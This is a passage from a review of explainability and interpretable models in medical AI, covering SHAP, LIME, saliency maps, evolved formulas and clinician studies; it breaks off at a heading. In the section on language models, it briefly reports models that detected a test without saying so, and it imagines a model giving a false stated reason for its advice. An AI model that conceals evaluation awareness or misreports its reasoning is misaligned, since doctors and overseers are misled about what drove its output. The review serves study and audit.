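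This confusion doesn't arise with the Mayo equation, which adds its inputs separately on the log-odds scale. If the average nodule is 11 mm wide and the inputs are treated as independent, the SHAP value for the width of a 15 mm nodule is the published coefficient multiplied by the difference from the average: 0.1274 × 4, or 0.51. Lundberg and Lee themselves write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

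### Heat maps on scans

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Many variants produce cleaner-looking maps.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. Plain gradient maps and those from a popular method called GradCAM changed. Maps from two other methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomized.

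Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. The team found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines and needs no training. A map that traces the outline of a lung could look like a sensible reason for a diagnosis even if it contained no information about the network.

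*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that another group disputed how general these failures are, arguing that the results depend on the images used. Guided backpropagation passed that group's revised test. A hospital would therefore need to repeat the check with its own network and scans.

A map that passes may still explain little. Rudin points out that it shows which pixels are important but not how the network uses them. In her example, the map explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the one explaining why it might show a flute.

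AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that all seven heat-map methods in one comparison located disease on chest X-rays less well than radiologists did. GradCAM was the best of the seven, but its average overlap with the reference outlines was 24% worse than the radiologists', and it did particularly badly on small abnormalities. The comparison can't distinguish errors in the maps from errors in the network, because even an accurate map would miss the diseased area if the network relied on something outside it. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* notes that some clinics already used such maps for quality assurance.

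### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Rudin's general argument against post-hoc explanation has five steps:

1. An explanation is a second model that is supposed to reproduce the behaviour of an opaque one.
2. If it reproduced that behaviour perfectly, it would equal the original, and people could use it instead.
3. The original would then have been readable all along, but we assumed that it was opaque.
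4. A readable explanation must therefore disagree with the opaque model for some patients.
5. Users can't know whether a particular explanation is one of the wrong ones, so they can't trust the explanation or the model.

The first step describes surrogates well but does not cover every kind of explanation, because an explanation can be simpler than the model by leaving things out, without containing anything false. In the three-tree forest, fast breathing and low pressure guarantee a flag at a threshold of 12%. This statement is much simpler than the forest and is never wrong, because it covers only patients with both findings. The SHAP values for model A are also correct as averages, and they mislead only readers who take them for the effect of removing a factor.

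The last step of Rudin's argument is also too strong. Rudin argues that nobody can trust an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time, because a tenth of the explanations are wrong. But a program can run the model and its surrogate on each patient and withhold the explanation whenever their answers differ. A surrogate that gives the same answer using different inputs, like the rule about race, is much harder to detect. This part of Rudin's objection is more serious, and it doesn't depend on the claim that every simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong.

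Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but argue that they can still be useful. They cite the philosopher Páez, who compares them to scientists' idealised models, which are false but still help people understand. They add that human experts' stated reasons often don't match how they reached a judgement, and that in one study heat maps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions. In their view, a doctor who can predict how a model's output will respond to changed inputs understands something real about the model.

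That is a reasonable standard, but some explanations fail it. A doctor who saw SHAP values of 0.5 and 0.5 would probably expect a risk of 0.5 after removing one factor, which is right for model B and wrong for model A. An approximation has to be accurate about the question the doctor is asking. This is hard to check in practice. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) defends the field, but concedes that explanations can be deceiving and that there is no objective truth to evaluate them against.

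### Different methods, different reasons

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared most about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Tests of six popular methods on four datasets confirmed that they often disagreed.

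In a separate online study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The people interviewed worked in technology and finance, but a doctor with less training in these methods is unlikely to find the choice easier.

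In recent tests on medical data, explanation methods still sometimes disagree. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, published in 2026, compared SHAP and LIME on five kinds of model. The two methods shared between one and four of their top five inputs, depending on the model and the stage of the disease. Average agreement was highest for the random forest, at 4 out of 5, and lowest for logistic regression, at 2.5, whose coefficients a doctor could have read directly.

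In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest correlation between different methods' rankings of the model's inputs was only about 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One method, permutation importance, shuffles an input among the test patients and measures how much accuracy drops. Because it measures performance across a whole group, its ranking may not match an explanation of one patient's prediction. By contrast, in *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME gave the same top three inputs: the heart's ejection fraction, diabetes and age.

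Agreement between two explanation methods is reassuring, but both can make the same mistake. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, on radiotherapy for breast cancer, notes that similar rankings don't show that the top inputs influence the prediction. The researchers therefore also altered highly ranked inputs to test the explanations against the model itself.

*Explainability in action* measured how often LIME's simple model put a patient in the same class as the random forest it was explaining. The rate was 92% to 98% in three medical datasets but only 54% for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. For nearly half of those patients, LIME explained a prediction the forest hadn't made. SHAP reproduced the forest's predicted probabilities perfectly, but only because SHAP values add up to the prediction by design, so it would score just as well on models A and B.

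### Inputs that overlap

Hospital records contain many inputs that carry nearly the same information, so an explanation method can assign credit among them in more than one defensible way. Suppose a model uses a patient's average number of visits a year and ignores the median, which is almost the same number. One version of SHAP gives all the credit to the average. Another splits it between the two because they are correlated in the data, even though changing the median would not change the prediction.

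La Cava and colleagues trained a logistic model of size 130 to find resistant hypertension. Many of its top inputs by SHAP value, such as the lowest HDL cholesterol result, had no obvious connection with the condition. When the team adjusted the values for correlations between inputs, the top inputs made much more sense and included the number of visits while on four or more drugs. The unadjusted list followed the model's coefficients, but the adjusted one followed relationships in the data, so a doctor who saw only the adjusted list would think the model more sensible than its coefficients suggest. For FEAT's six-item formula, the same adjustment spread importance a little more widely among the inputs but didn't change the overall interpretation.

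Many SHAP programs assume that the inputs are independent, which Lundberg and Lee describe as an optional simplification. When such a program treats some of a patient's inputs as unknown, it fills them in with values from other patients, whether or not those values fit the patient's remaining inputs. It may, for example, combine one patient's systolic pressure of 90 with another's diastolic pressure of 110, which is impossible because systolic pressure is always higher than diastolic. The model had no such patients to learn from, but its output for them still affects the explanation of a real patient's prediction.

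Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a dishonest developer could build a model that discriminates by race while LIME and SHAP attribute its decisions to harmless inputs. A hospital therefore can't treat an explanation that shows no discrimination as proof that a company's secret model is fair.

### Ersatz understanding

In 2021, two groups of researchers argued against requiring explanations from medical AI. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) wrote that current explanation methods were unlikely to build trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when doctors decide about individual patients. They recommended rigorous testing as a more direct way to reach those goals.

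Babic and colleagues called the false impression of understanding a model after reading a plausible explanation of it "ersatz understanding". An example would be a doctor who sees the SHAP values for model A and concludes that each factor causes half the risk. They added that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation of the same scan, and that people tend to fit explanations into stories they already believe. If a model makes a harmful mistake, an inaccurate explanation of its output can also mislead investigators.

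They did not object to opaque models as such. For a network that detects abnormal heart rhythms, they considered accuracy more important than understanding. For allocating scarce dialysis machines to patients, they preferred a readable model even if it was less accurate, because the reasons for such decisions should be clear beforehand. They also did not object to researchers using explanations to generate ideas for further testing.

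One of their proposals, letting users change a patient's inputs and run the model again, would resolve the example of models A and B. A doctor could remove one factor and see whether the predicted risk fell to 0 or 0.5. The answer would be exactly right about the model, but it wouldn't show what would happen if the doctor treated that factor in the real patient. With dozens of inputs, the doctor would also have to guess which combinations were worth trying.

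Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence, yet medicine relies on them. They suggest giving doctors more than an explanation, such as information about how a company designed the model, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. This would probably help, but much of the reason to follow the model would then come from the evidence about its reliability, not from the explanation.

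### Searching for faults

Explanations are more useful to people who inspect a model before patients depend on it. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies. Every wolf in its 20 training pictures stood in snow and no husky did, so the model learned to detect snow. The researchers showed 10 of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations that highlighted the background, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

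The team also found a fault that nobody had planted. A model that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism was 94% accurate on test messages from the same collection. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. Its accuracy was 57% on a new set of websites. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a similar danger in a medical dataset, where patients' identification numbers were strongly correlated with the diagnosis. An explanation that listed the identification number as a reason would expose the problem.

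CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives an example from brain scans. A model correctly reported a tumour, but an explanation method showed that the model was relying on the patient's eyeball. This was a common flaw in such models, and developers now often remove the eyes and skull from the images before training.

An inspector can tolerate some wrong explanations because each one is only something to check. If a heat map highlights the eyeball, the inspector can cover the eyeball and rerun the model to see whether the result changes. A doctor with a patient waiting seldom has time for this. An inspector also sees explanations for many patients, so a pattern like the snow can stand out even if some of the explanations are wrong. Ghassemi has called explanations for individual patients a false hope, but she has supported their use in inspection. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and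 accuracy* reports a 2020 talk in which she warned that explanations can make people trust bad advice but recommended them for auditing and monitoring models.

The greater danger in an audit is a fault that the explanations don't reveal. SHAP values could probably have shown the pneumonia researchers whether asthma lowered their neural networks' predictions, but someone would still have had to notice any other harmful patterns and recognise them as dangerous. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that explanations may not reveal when a model relies on misleading correlations. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, concludes that unstable results, limited fidelity and too little clinical testing still undermine these methods.

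### Reasons written by language models

A language model can turn a list of SHAP values into sentences that are easier to read. For the patient in the three-tree forest, it might write that fast breathing and low blood pressure suggest shock. That would be medically sensible, but the idea of shock would come from the language model's medical knowledge, not from the forest. A doctor could easily mistake it for part of the forest's calculation. The explanation would also have the same weaknesses as the SHAP values it was based on.

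Some language models make the prediction themselves and then generate an explanation. This explanation is a further output of the same network and may not match the calculation that produced the prediction. In the work of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, models detected a test without mentioning it, which shows that a written output can leave out something important.

A medically sound reason may not be the one that determined the result. Hatherley and colleagues give the example of a manager who rejects an improvement to the company's technical systems and blames the budget, but is really worried about their own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to refuse, but the manager would refuse even with the money. Similarly, a language model might advise against an operation and cite poor kidney function when the patient's age determined the advice. A doctor who then worked to improve the patient's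 kidney function would be acting on the wrong reason.

An auditor can test whether a written explanation reflects what drove the advice by editing the patient's record. If the advice stays the same when the kidney results are changed to normal, kidney function was not solely responsible for it, though it may have been one of several sufficient reasons. If changing only the age changes the advice, an explanation that doesn't mention age left out something important. Language models can also give different answers to the same record, so the auditor would have to run each version many times to tell whether the edit caused the change.

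## How much accuracy does a short formula give up?

La Cava and colleagues compared short evolved formulas with an opaque model. They trained each method on the same 899 primary care patients and tested it on 300 others. The task was to predict what a physician who reviewed the patient's chart had concluded about three conditions. The table gives the AUPRC on the test patients.

| Model | Hypertension | Hypertension with unexplained low potassium | Resistant hypertension |
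|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved formula (FEAT) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Logistic model trained to drop weak inputs | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Logistic model that keeps all inputs | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| Decision tree | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The formula's AUPRC practically matched the forest's for the first two conditions but was 0.12 lower for resistant hypertension. For that condition, the difference in AUROC was smaller, at 0.93 for the formula and 0.96 for the forest. La Cava and colleagues marked as joint best any model whose 95% interval overlapped the leader's. The formula qualified because its AUPRC interval, 0.69 to 0.85, overlapped the forest's, 0.84 to 0.94. This rule is lenient, and a direct test of the difference would have been more sensitive because both models ranked the same patients.

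The team also used cross-validation, which splits the training patients into five parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other four. Over 50 repeats, the formulas for resistant hypertension had a typical AUPRC of 0.69 and the forests 0.75. Both figures are lower than on the test patients, probably in large part because only 11% of the training patients had the condition, compared with 24% of the test patients. The team had deliberately added 100 patients flagged by simple rules to the test set. The gap of 0.06 is probably the steadier estimate, since the gap of 0.12 on the test patients comes from one formula, one forest and 73 cases. On the balanced logistic loss, the error that FEAT is designed to reduce, the formula and the forest did about equally well.

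La Cava and colleagues also measured how the formula would perform as an alert on the 200 test patients they had drawn at random. At a threshold of 40%, it had a sensitivity of 62% and, assuming that 7.5% of patients have resistant hypertension, a positive predictive value of 70%. Of 1,000 primary care patients, 75 would then have the condition. The formula would flag about 66 patients, 46 of them correctly, and miss 29. If one in five patients with resistant hypertension has the hormone disorder the team was looking for, about 9 of the flagged patients and 6 of the missed patients would have it.

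Sensitivity was 82% in training, which would mean finding about 61 of the 75. The drop may reflect overfitting or chance. A random group of 200 patients would include only about 15 to 22 with the condition, so each missed case lowers sensitivity by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points.

### Twenty-five intensive care tasks

For a broader test, La Cava and colleagues trained models on 35,621 intensive care patients to recognise 25 conditions, and tested them on 6,281. The opaque model was a long short-term memory network, a deep network that processes measurements in the order staff took them. The table shows averages over the 25 conditions.

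| Model | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, up to 10 features | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| FEAT, up to 10 features | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression, up to 100 features | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| FEAT, up to 100 features | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Deep network | 0.77 | 0.41 |

FEAT did about as well with ten features as logistic regression did with 100. The comparison at ten features favours FEAT somewhat, because one of its features can combine several inputs. With 100 features, FEAT closed only part of the gap to the network, and La Cava and colleagues doubt that anyone could understand such a formula intuitively. The size of the gap also varied by condition.

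Part of the network's advantage may come from its data. Its input was the series of measurements, while FEAT could use only summaries of each series. Unlike in the hypertension study, an automatic procedure produced these summaries without medical knowledge, and La Cava and colleagues expect that summaries designed by experts would have improved some of the formulas.

### Copying a score and predicting an outcome

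Brush, the newer program with if-then rules, did almost perfectly on a different kind of test. Aldeia and colleagues used data from 10,000 emergency patients to test how well each method could reproduce the high-risk warnings of the CART and simplified MEWS scores. For the CART warnings, the average AUPRC was 1.00 for random forests, 0.99 for Brush and for plain decision trees, 0.75 for logistic regression and 0.69 for FEAT. Brush did slightly worse on the MEWS warnings. Aldeia and colleagues acknowledge that decision trees did better than both evolved methods on these rule-based tasks. The trees had only a few dozen parts, so they were about as readable as Brush's formulas.

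The methods ranked differently on mean arterial pressure, which is a weighted sum of two measurements. Brush and FEAT both had an R² (the share of the variation that a model accounts for) of 1.00, while decision trees averaged 0.81. Arithmetic formulas suit a weighted sum, whereas trees, like tables of points, consist of thresholds. These results therefore show which method best fits the form of a known rule, but nobody knows the form of the rule for a patient's risk of dying.

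Copying MEWS is also easier than predicting an outcome because a patient's measurements fully determine the score, so a model can in principle be right every time. But if 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them die, no model can identify those 30 from the records. A perfect copy of MEWS would predict deterioration no better than MEWS does.

Deng and colleagues, who built thresholds in clinical units into their formulas, ran a similar test. They divided patients into high and low risk by composite scores and compared their formulas with explainable boosting machines, a modern version of the additive model that Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. The boosting machines had an AUROC of 0.996 or higher on all three datasets. Deng and colleagues attribute the near-perfect results in intensive care to how they made the scores, which they calculated from the same measurements that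 the models used as inputs.

Their formulas were much less accurate even on this easy test, with average AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.52 on the two intensive care datasets and 0.71 on the health survey. In another comparison with the same search budget, the formulas averaged 0.93 and 0.88 on the intensive care datasets, beating AutoScore, a program that produces tables of points. The change from 0.52 to 0.88 on one dataset suggests that the search is unstable, and a hospital that ran it once could get a good formula or a useless one.

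### Is the trade-off a myth?

In the paper that argued against explaining black boxes, Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results. For such data, Rudin wrote, complex models often perform no better than much simpler ones once the inputs are well prepared. People who can read a model can also find and correct faults in the data, which may make the next version more accurate. Most comparisons train each model once on fixed data, so they don't measure this benefit.

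Rudin's more theoretical argument concerns the Rashomon set, the collection of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Rudin argued that many datasets allow a large and varied set of models whose error exceeds the best model's by no more than people are willing to accept. A large set of these models is likely to include at least one that people can read, and that model would lose little accuracy.

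The argument makes a readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one, because every model in a large set could be complicated. Whether a given formula belongs to the set also depends on how researchers measure error. If the forest for resistant hypertension counts as the best model, the formula belongs only if the set allows an AUPRC 0.12 lower or an AUROC 0.03 lower than the forest's. Under balanced logistic loss, the formula belongs even if the set allows almost no extra error. And even if a short, accurate formula exists, the search may not find it, since symbolic regression is NP-hard, as Virgolin and Pissis proved.

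How much accuracy a short formula gives up depends partly on how much chance affects the outcomes. If much of what happens to patients can't be predicted from their records, fine detail adds little, and a rough model can come close to the best one. If the records almost completely determine the answer, a complex model can be much more accurate, but only if the true pattern is complicated. A simple rule can easily recognise ordinary hypertension, so the forest did not improve on it. The forest was more accurate for resistant hypertension, which depends on combinations of drugs, visits and other diseases.

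### Logistic regression against machine learning

In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) gathered 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that compared logistic regression with methods such as random forests, neural networks and single decision trees. The studies covered many diseases and had a median of 1,250 patients and 19 candidate inputs. They contained 282 comparisons of AUROC.

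The reviewers judged whether each comparison was fair, checking, for example, whether researchers had adjusted a model using the same patients they later tested it on, or had given the two methods different inputs. In the 145 comparisons at low risk of such bias, the average difference between the methods was zero. In the other 137, machine learning did better on average by 0.34 on a logarithmic scale, which would raise an AUROC of 0.75 to about 0.81. Much of the apparent advantage of machine learning may therefore have come from flawed comparisons. The fair comparisons don't rule out a difference, however. If logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.75, the 95% interval for machine learning's average would run from 0.71 to 0.78.

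Some researchers expect machine learning to outperform logistic regression when there are very many inputs. In the review's 23 comparisons with more than 100 inputs, the median difference was −0.005, slightly in favour of logistic regression. All 23 were at high risk of bias, so they are weak evidence either way. The evidence on calibration had a larger gap, since 79% of the studies did not address it.

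These findings support Rudin's claim, but they are only indirect evidence about short formulas, since a logistic model can be too long to read. The studies also predate many current methods, and boosted trees were not among the four most common types of model.

### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

Recent comparisons often include tabular foundation models, which are large deep networks trained in advance on millions of simulated tables. TabPFN is the best-known example. A hospital gives the network a table of past patients with known outcomes, and the network estimates the risk for new patients in one pass, without further training. To follow a prediction, a reader would have to trace both the network and the whole table, so the model is at least as opaque as an ordinary deep network.

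In *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026), Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues tested TabPFN and twelve older methods on twelve tasks, each with 788 to 139,528 patients. Among the older methods, boosted trees had the highest AUROC in eleven tasks and a random forest in the other, so logistic regression was never the best. TabPFN beat the best older method in two tasks and lost to it in ten, but most differences were within 0.02. The comparison slightly favors the older methods because Shaktah and colleagues chose the best of the twelve for each task after seeing the results.

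Foundation models may do best on small datasets. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the foundation model TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on small datasets on diabetes (0.842 against 0.828) and heart disease (0.901 against 0.885). XGBoost scored higher on two large intensive care datasets (0.819 against 0.792, and 0.792 against 0.759).

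Studies of single diseases give mixed results for logistic regression:

- *Prediction of cognitive impairment in Parkinson’s disease using TabPFN* reports AUROCs of 0.822 for TabPFN, 0.787 for a random forest and 0.728 for logistic regression, all with the same ten inputs. The sample was small, and the forest's results varied by about 0.1 between parts of the data.
- In *Development and external validation of an interpretable early prediction model*, on acute kidney injury, TabPFN was again the best, with tree ensembles slightly behind and linear models further back.
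- Logistic regression had the highest AUROC in *Machine learning models for predicting metabolic syndrome to support clinical decision-making*, a study of adults with HIV, although other methods were close.
- *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reviewed models that predict which stroke patients will not recover well even if doctors reopen the blocked artery. Regression models had an average AUROC of 0.83, with a range of 0.78 to 0.87. Machine learning models averaged 0.81, but ranged from 0.65 to 0.98.

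Accuracy can depend more on the prediction problem than on the type of model. In *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026), the AUROC of logistic regression ranged from 0.63 to 0.98 across nine datasets. That range is far wider than the gaps between methods in most of these studies.

The newer studies weaken the strong form of Rudin's claim. Boosted trees and foundation models often have an advantage on structured data, though usually a small one. None of these comparisons included an evolved formula, so the most direct evidence still comes from the people who develop programs that evolve them. Cava Lab's *Intelligible Predictive Models* states, based on hundreds of general regression problems, that symbolic regression can match or beat leading opaque models on many tasks. It adds that researchers still need to study these methods in routine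 care.

### Heart failure and small datasets

In Wilstrup and Cave's study of only 299 patients with heart failure, a survival model predicted deaths better after a symbolic regression program had transformed its inputs. The comparison shows that transforming inputs this way can improve a readable model, but not that the result can match an opaque one. Both researchers worked for Abzu, which sells the program, so an independent replication on other patients would be valuable.

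A short formula has few coefficients to fit, which should help when data are scarce. But the search that produces it may try tens of thousands of candidates, and with only a few hundred patients, some will fit well by luck. A three-term formula therefore needs testing on new patients as much as a random forest does.

### At a new hospital

Simple models might lose less accuracy than complex ones when used in new places, because they have less capacity to learn local quirks. La Cava and colleagues tested this by training models on patients from 70% of the primary care practices and testing them on those from the other 30%. For hypertension with low potassium, the formula's AUPRC fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the forest's from 0.96 to 0.88. For resistant hypertension, the formula's AUPRC fell by 0.01, to 0.77, and the forest's by 0.05, which would still leave the forest ahead at about 0.85.

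The pattern fits the theory, but the intervals were wide, and the formula's ran from 0.63 to 0.89 for resistant hypertension. All the practices belonged to one health system, and La Cava and colleagues did not test the formulas in another. One of the six items counts mentions of hypertension in clinical notes, and doctors elsewhere may write longer or shorter notes. The Mayo equation, which is also short, did much worse in a group of Chinese patients.

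An opaque model's advantage on patients from its original source may also disappear on patients from elsewhere. In *Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model*, TabPFN had an AUROC of 0.964 on test patients from the original source, and XGBoost had 0.890. On outside patients, TabPFN had 0.858 and XGBoost had 0.912, although the intervals overlapped. A hospital that chose TabPFN based on the first result might have picked the less accurate model for its own patients.

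Calibration can fail at a new site even if the model still ranks patients well. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known and compared three foundation models with a penalised logistic regression. In 44 of the 48 main scenarios, the newest TabPFN's calibration error was equivalent to that of logistic regression, and in the other four it was lower. The margin for equivalence was so wide that in 12 of the scenarios even a perfect model would have counted only as equivalent. In 1,000 further scenarios with random settings, the foundation models had clearly lower error than logistic regression in 25% to 38% and clearly higher error in none.

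Ebrahim also tested the models on four real clinical datasets. None of them coped with a change in how common the outcome was, but recalibration on 500 local patients largely repaired the predictions. The usual method adjusts the log-odds:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The computer chooses a and b to fit the local outcomes. If b is 1 and a is −0.7, this halves every patient's odds, so a predicted risk of 40% becomes 25%. Recalibration works for a forest as well as for a formula because it uses only the model's predictions. But recalibrating on too few local patients can increase the error. In one simulated scenario, recalibration on 100 patients raised TabPFN's average error from about 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

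### Images, waveforms and free text

The comparisons so far use tables in which each column has a medical meaning. A scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has a million inputs, and no single pixel means anything to a doctor. If the patient moves slightly to the left, almost every input changes even though the diagnosis stays the same, so a short formula based on six pixels would be useless. Deep networks avoid this problem by detecting edges and shapes wherever they occur, which takes far more calculations than anyone could read.

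Waveforms present the same difficulty. A ten-second heart tracing from 12 leads, at 500 measurements a second, contains 60,000 numbers, and a doctor looks for the shape and timing of the beats. In free text, the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Christodoulou and colleagues excluded images, signals and other data with very many inputs from their review, so their finding of no difference does not extend to such data. They also note that machine learning tends to succeed where chance plays a small part, as in recognising handwriting, and that chance often plays a larger part in clinical prediction.

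A short formula can still use such data if a person or another model first turns them into a few meaningful inputs. For the Mayo equation, a radiologist measures the nodule on the scan and judges whether its edge is spiky. A deep network could supply the same two inputs. The formula would stay readable, but those inputs would come from an opaque model, and anything else in the scan would be lost. If the network wrongly reported a spiky edge for the 65-year-old smoker from the first section, whose nodule is smooth, the predicted probability of cancer would rise from 31% to 56%. A clinician couldn't find the mistake by checking the equation and would have to look at the scan.

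## Do clinicians decide better when they can see how a model works?

Brush's copy of the CART score wrongly classifies some patients who take 22 breaths a minute as high risk. A nurse could find this mistake by reading the formula. But this would improve a decision only if the nurse looked at the formula during a shift, understood it, noticed that it was wrong for the patient, and overruled it. The nurse would also have to follow the formula when it is right, since ignoring correct warnings does harm too. An explanation added to an opaque model would improve decisions only under the same conditions.

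### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a model, while reliance is the model's influence on what a person does. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) drew this distinction in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, which reports an experiment on estimating the age of a fetus from an ultrasound scan. They call reliance appropriate if a person moves towards the model's estimate when, and only when, it is closer to the truth than the person's own first estimate.

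Suppose a sonographer (an ultrasound specialist) estimates a gestational age of 140 days and the model estimates 150. If the true age is 155 days, the sonographer should move towards the model's estimate, and not doing so is underreliance. If the true age is 138 days, moving towards the model's estimate is overreliance, which means following a model's advice when it is wrong.

People can score well on this measure by trusting the model blindly. If the model is closer to the truth on 80% of scans, a sonographer who always moves towards its estimate scores 80% without judging any of the scans. To find out whether people can tell good advice from bad, researchers have to look separately at the cases the model gets wrong.

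### Pricing apartments with a readable model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested readable models in four experiments with 3,800 laypeople, who predicted apartment prices with help from a linear model. In the first experiment, some participants had a model with two inputs and others had one with eight. About half of each group saw the model's coefficients, and the rest saw only its prediction. The two-input model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. The two models gave the same prediction for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

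People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so the model was simulatable in Lipton's sense. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs. On typical apartments, they would have done better to follow the model, which was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

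The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms. Participants who saw the coefficients could have worked this out, yet they stayed closer to the model's price than those who saw only the result.

The same thing happened in two of the other three experiments. In the exception, participants had estimated every price themselves before they learned about the model, and showing them the coefficients did no harm. The fourth experiment tested a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who saw the warning, showing the coefficients also made no significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team suspects that the coefficients gave people so many numbers to look at that they overlooked how odd the apartment was. In the first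 two experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients made the largest errors in their own predictions.

The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, and a doctor may be quicker to spot an unusual patient. But the results contradict the assumption that people who can follow a calculation will notice when it goes wrong. They also suggest a cheap remedy, which is to have the software warn staff when a patient is unlike those in the training data. Such a warning works for a random forest as well as for a formula.

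### Heat maps that revealed the fault

Most of the clinicians in the experiments below saw a prediction from a deep network or a language model, with or without an explanation. None of the clinicians used evolved formulas or scores like MEWS.

In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states took part, and 226 of them were randomly assigned to see explanations. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The explanations were heat maps on the patients' chest X-rays.

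Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time, as Axios reports in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Healthcare Dive gives the changes from that baseline, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | about −9 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model, and this small improvement was not statistically significant.

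The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that the maps explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could see this evidence of bias and still did worse than they had done alone. Perhaps they didn't study the maps, or saw coloured bones but didn't realise what that implied about the prediction.

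### More detail on the screen

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians’ Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, studied 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, who classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone and then with a network's classification. Later rounds added probabilities, then the tumour's estimated location, and finally separate areas of high and low confidence.

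The clinicians were more accurate with any version of the system than without it. They were right on about 74% of images when they saw only the classification. Seeing probabilities made almost no difference, but accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower in each of the last two rounds. Trust did not change significantly between the rounds. In the last round, they also took longer and found the suggestions harder to understand.

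Everyone went through the rounds in the same order, so tiredness could explain part of the drop. The added details also described the network's output, not how the network reached it, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of crowded screens than about the effect of understanding a model.

Other researchers have found that explanations make little difference in either direction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time. This rose to 87.7% when they saw a network's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but only the first improvement was significant. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies they reviewed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

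### Ten clinicians, ten responses

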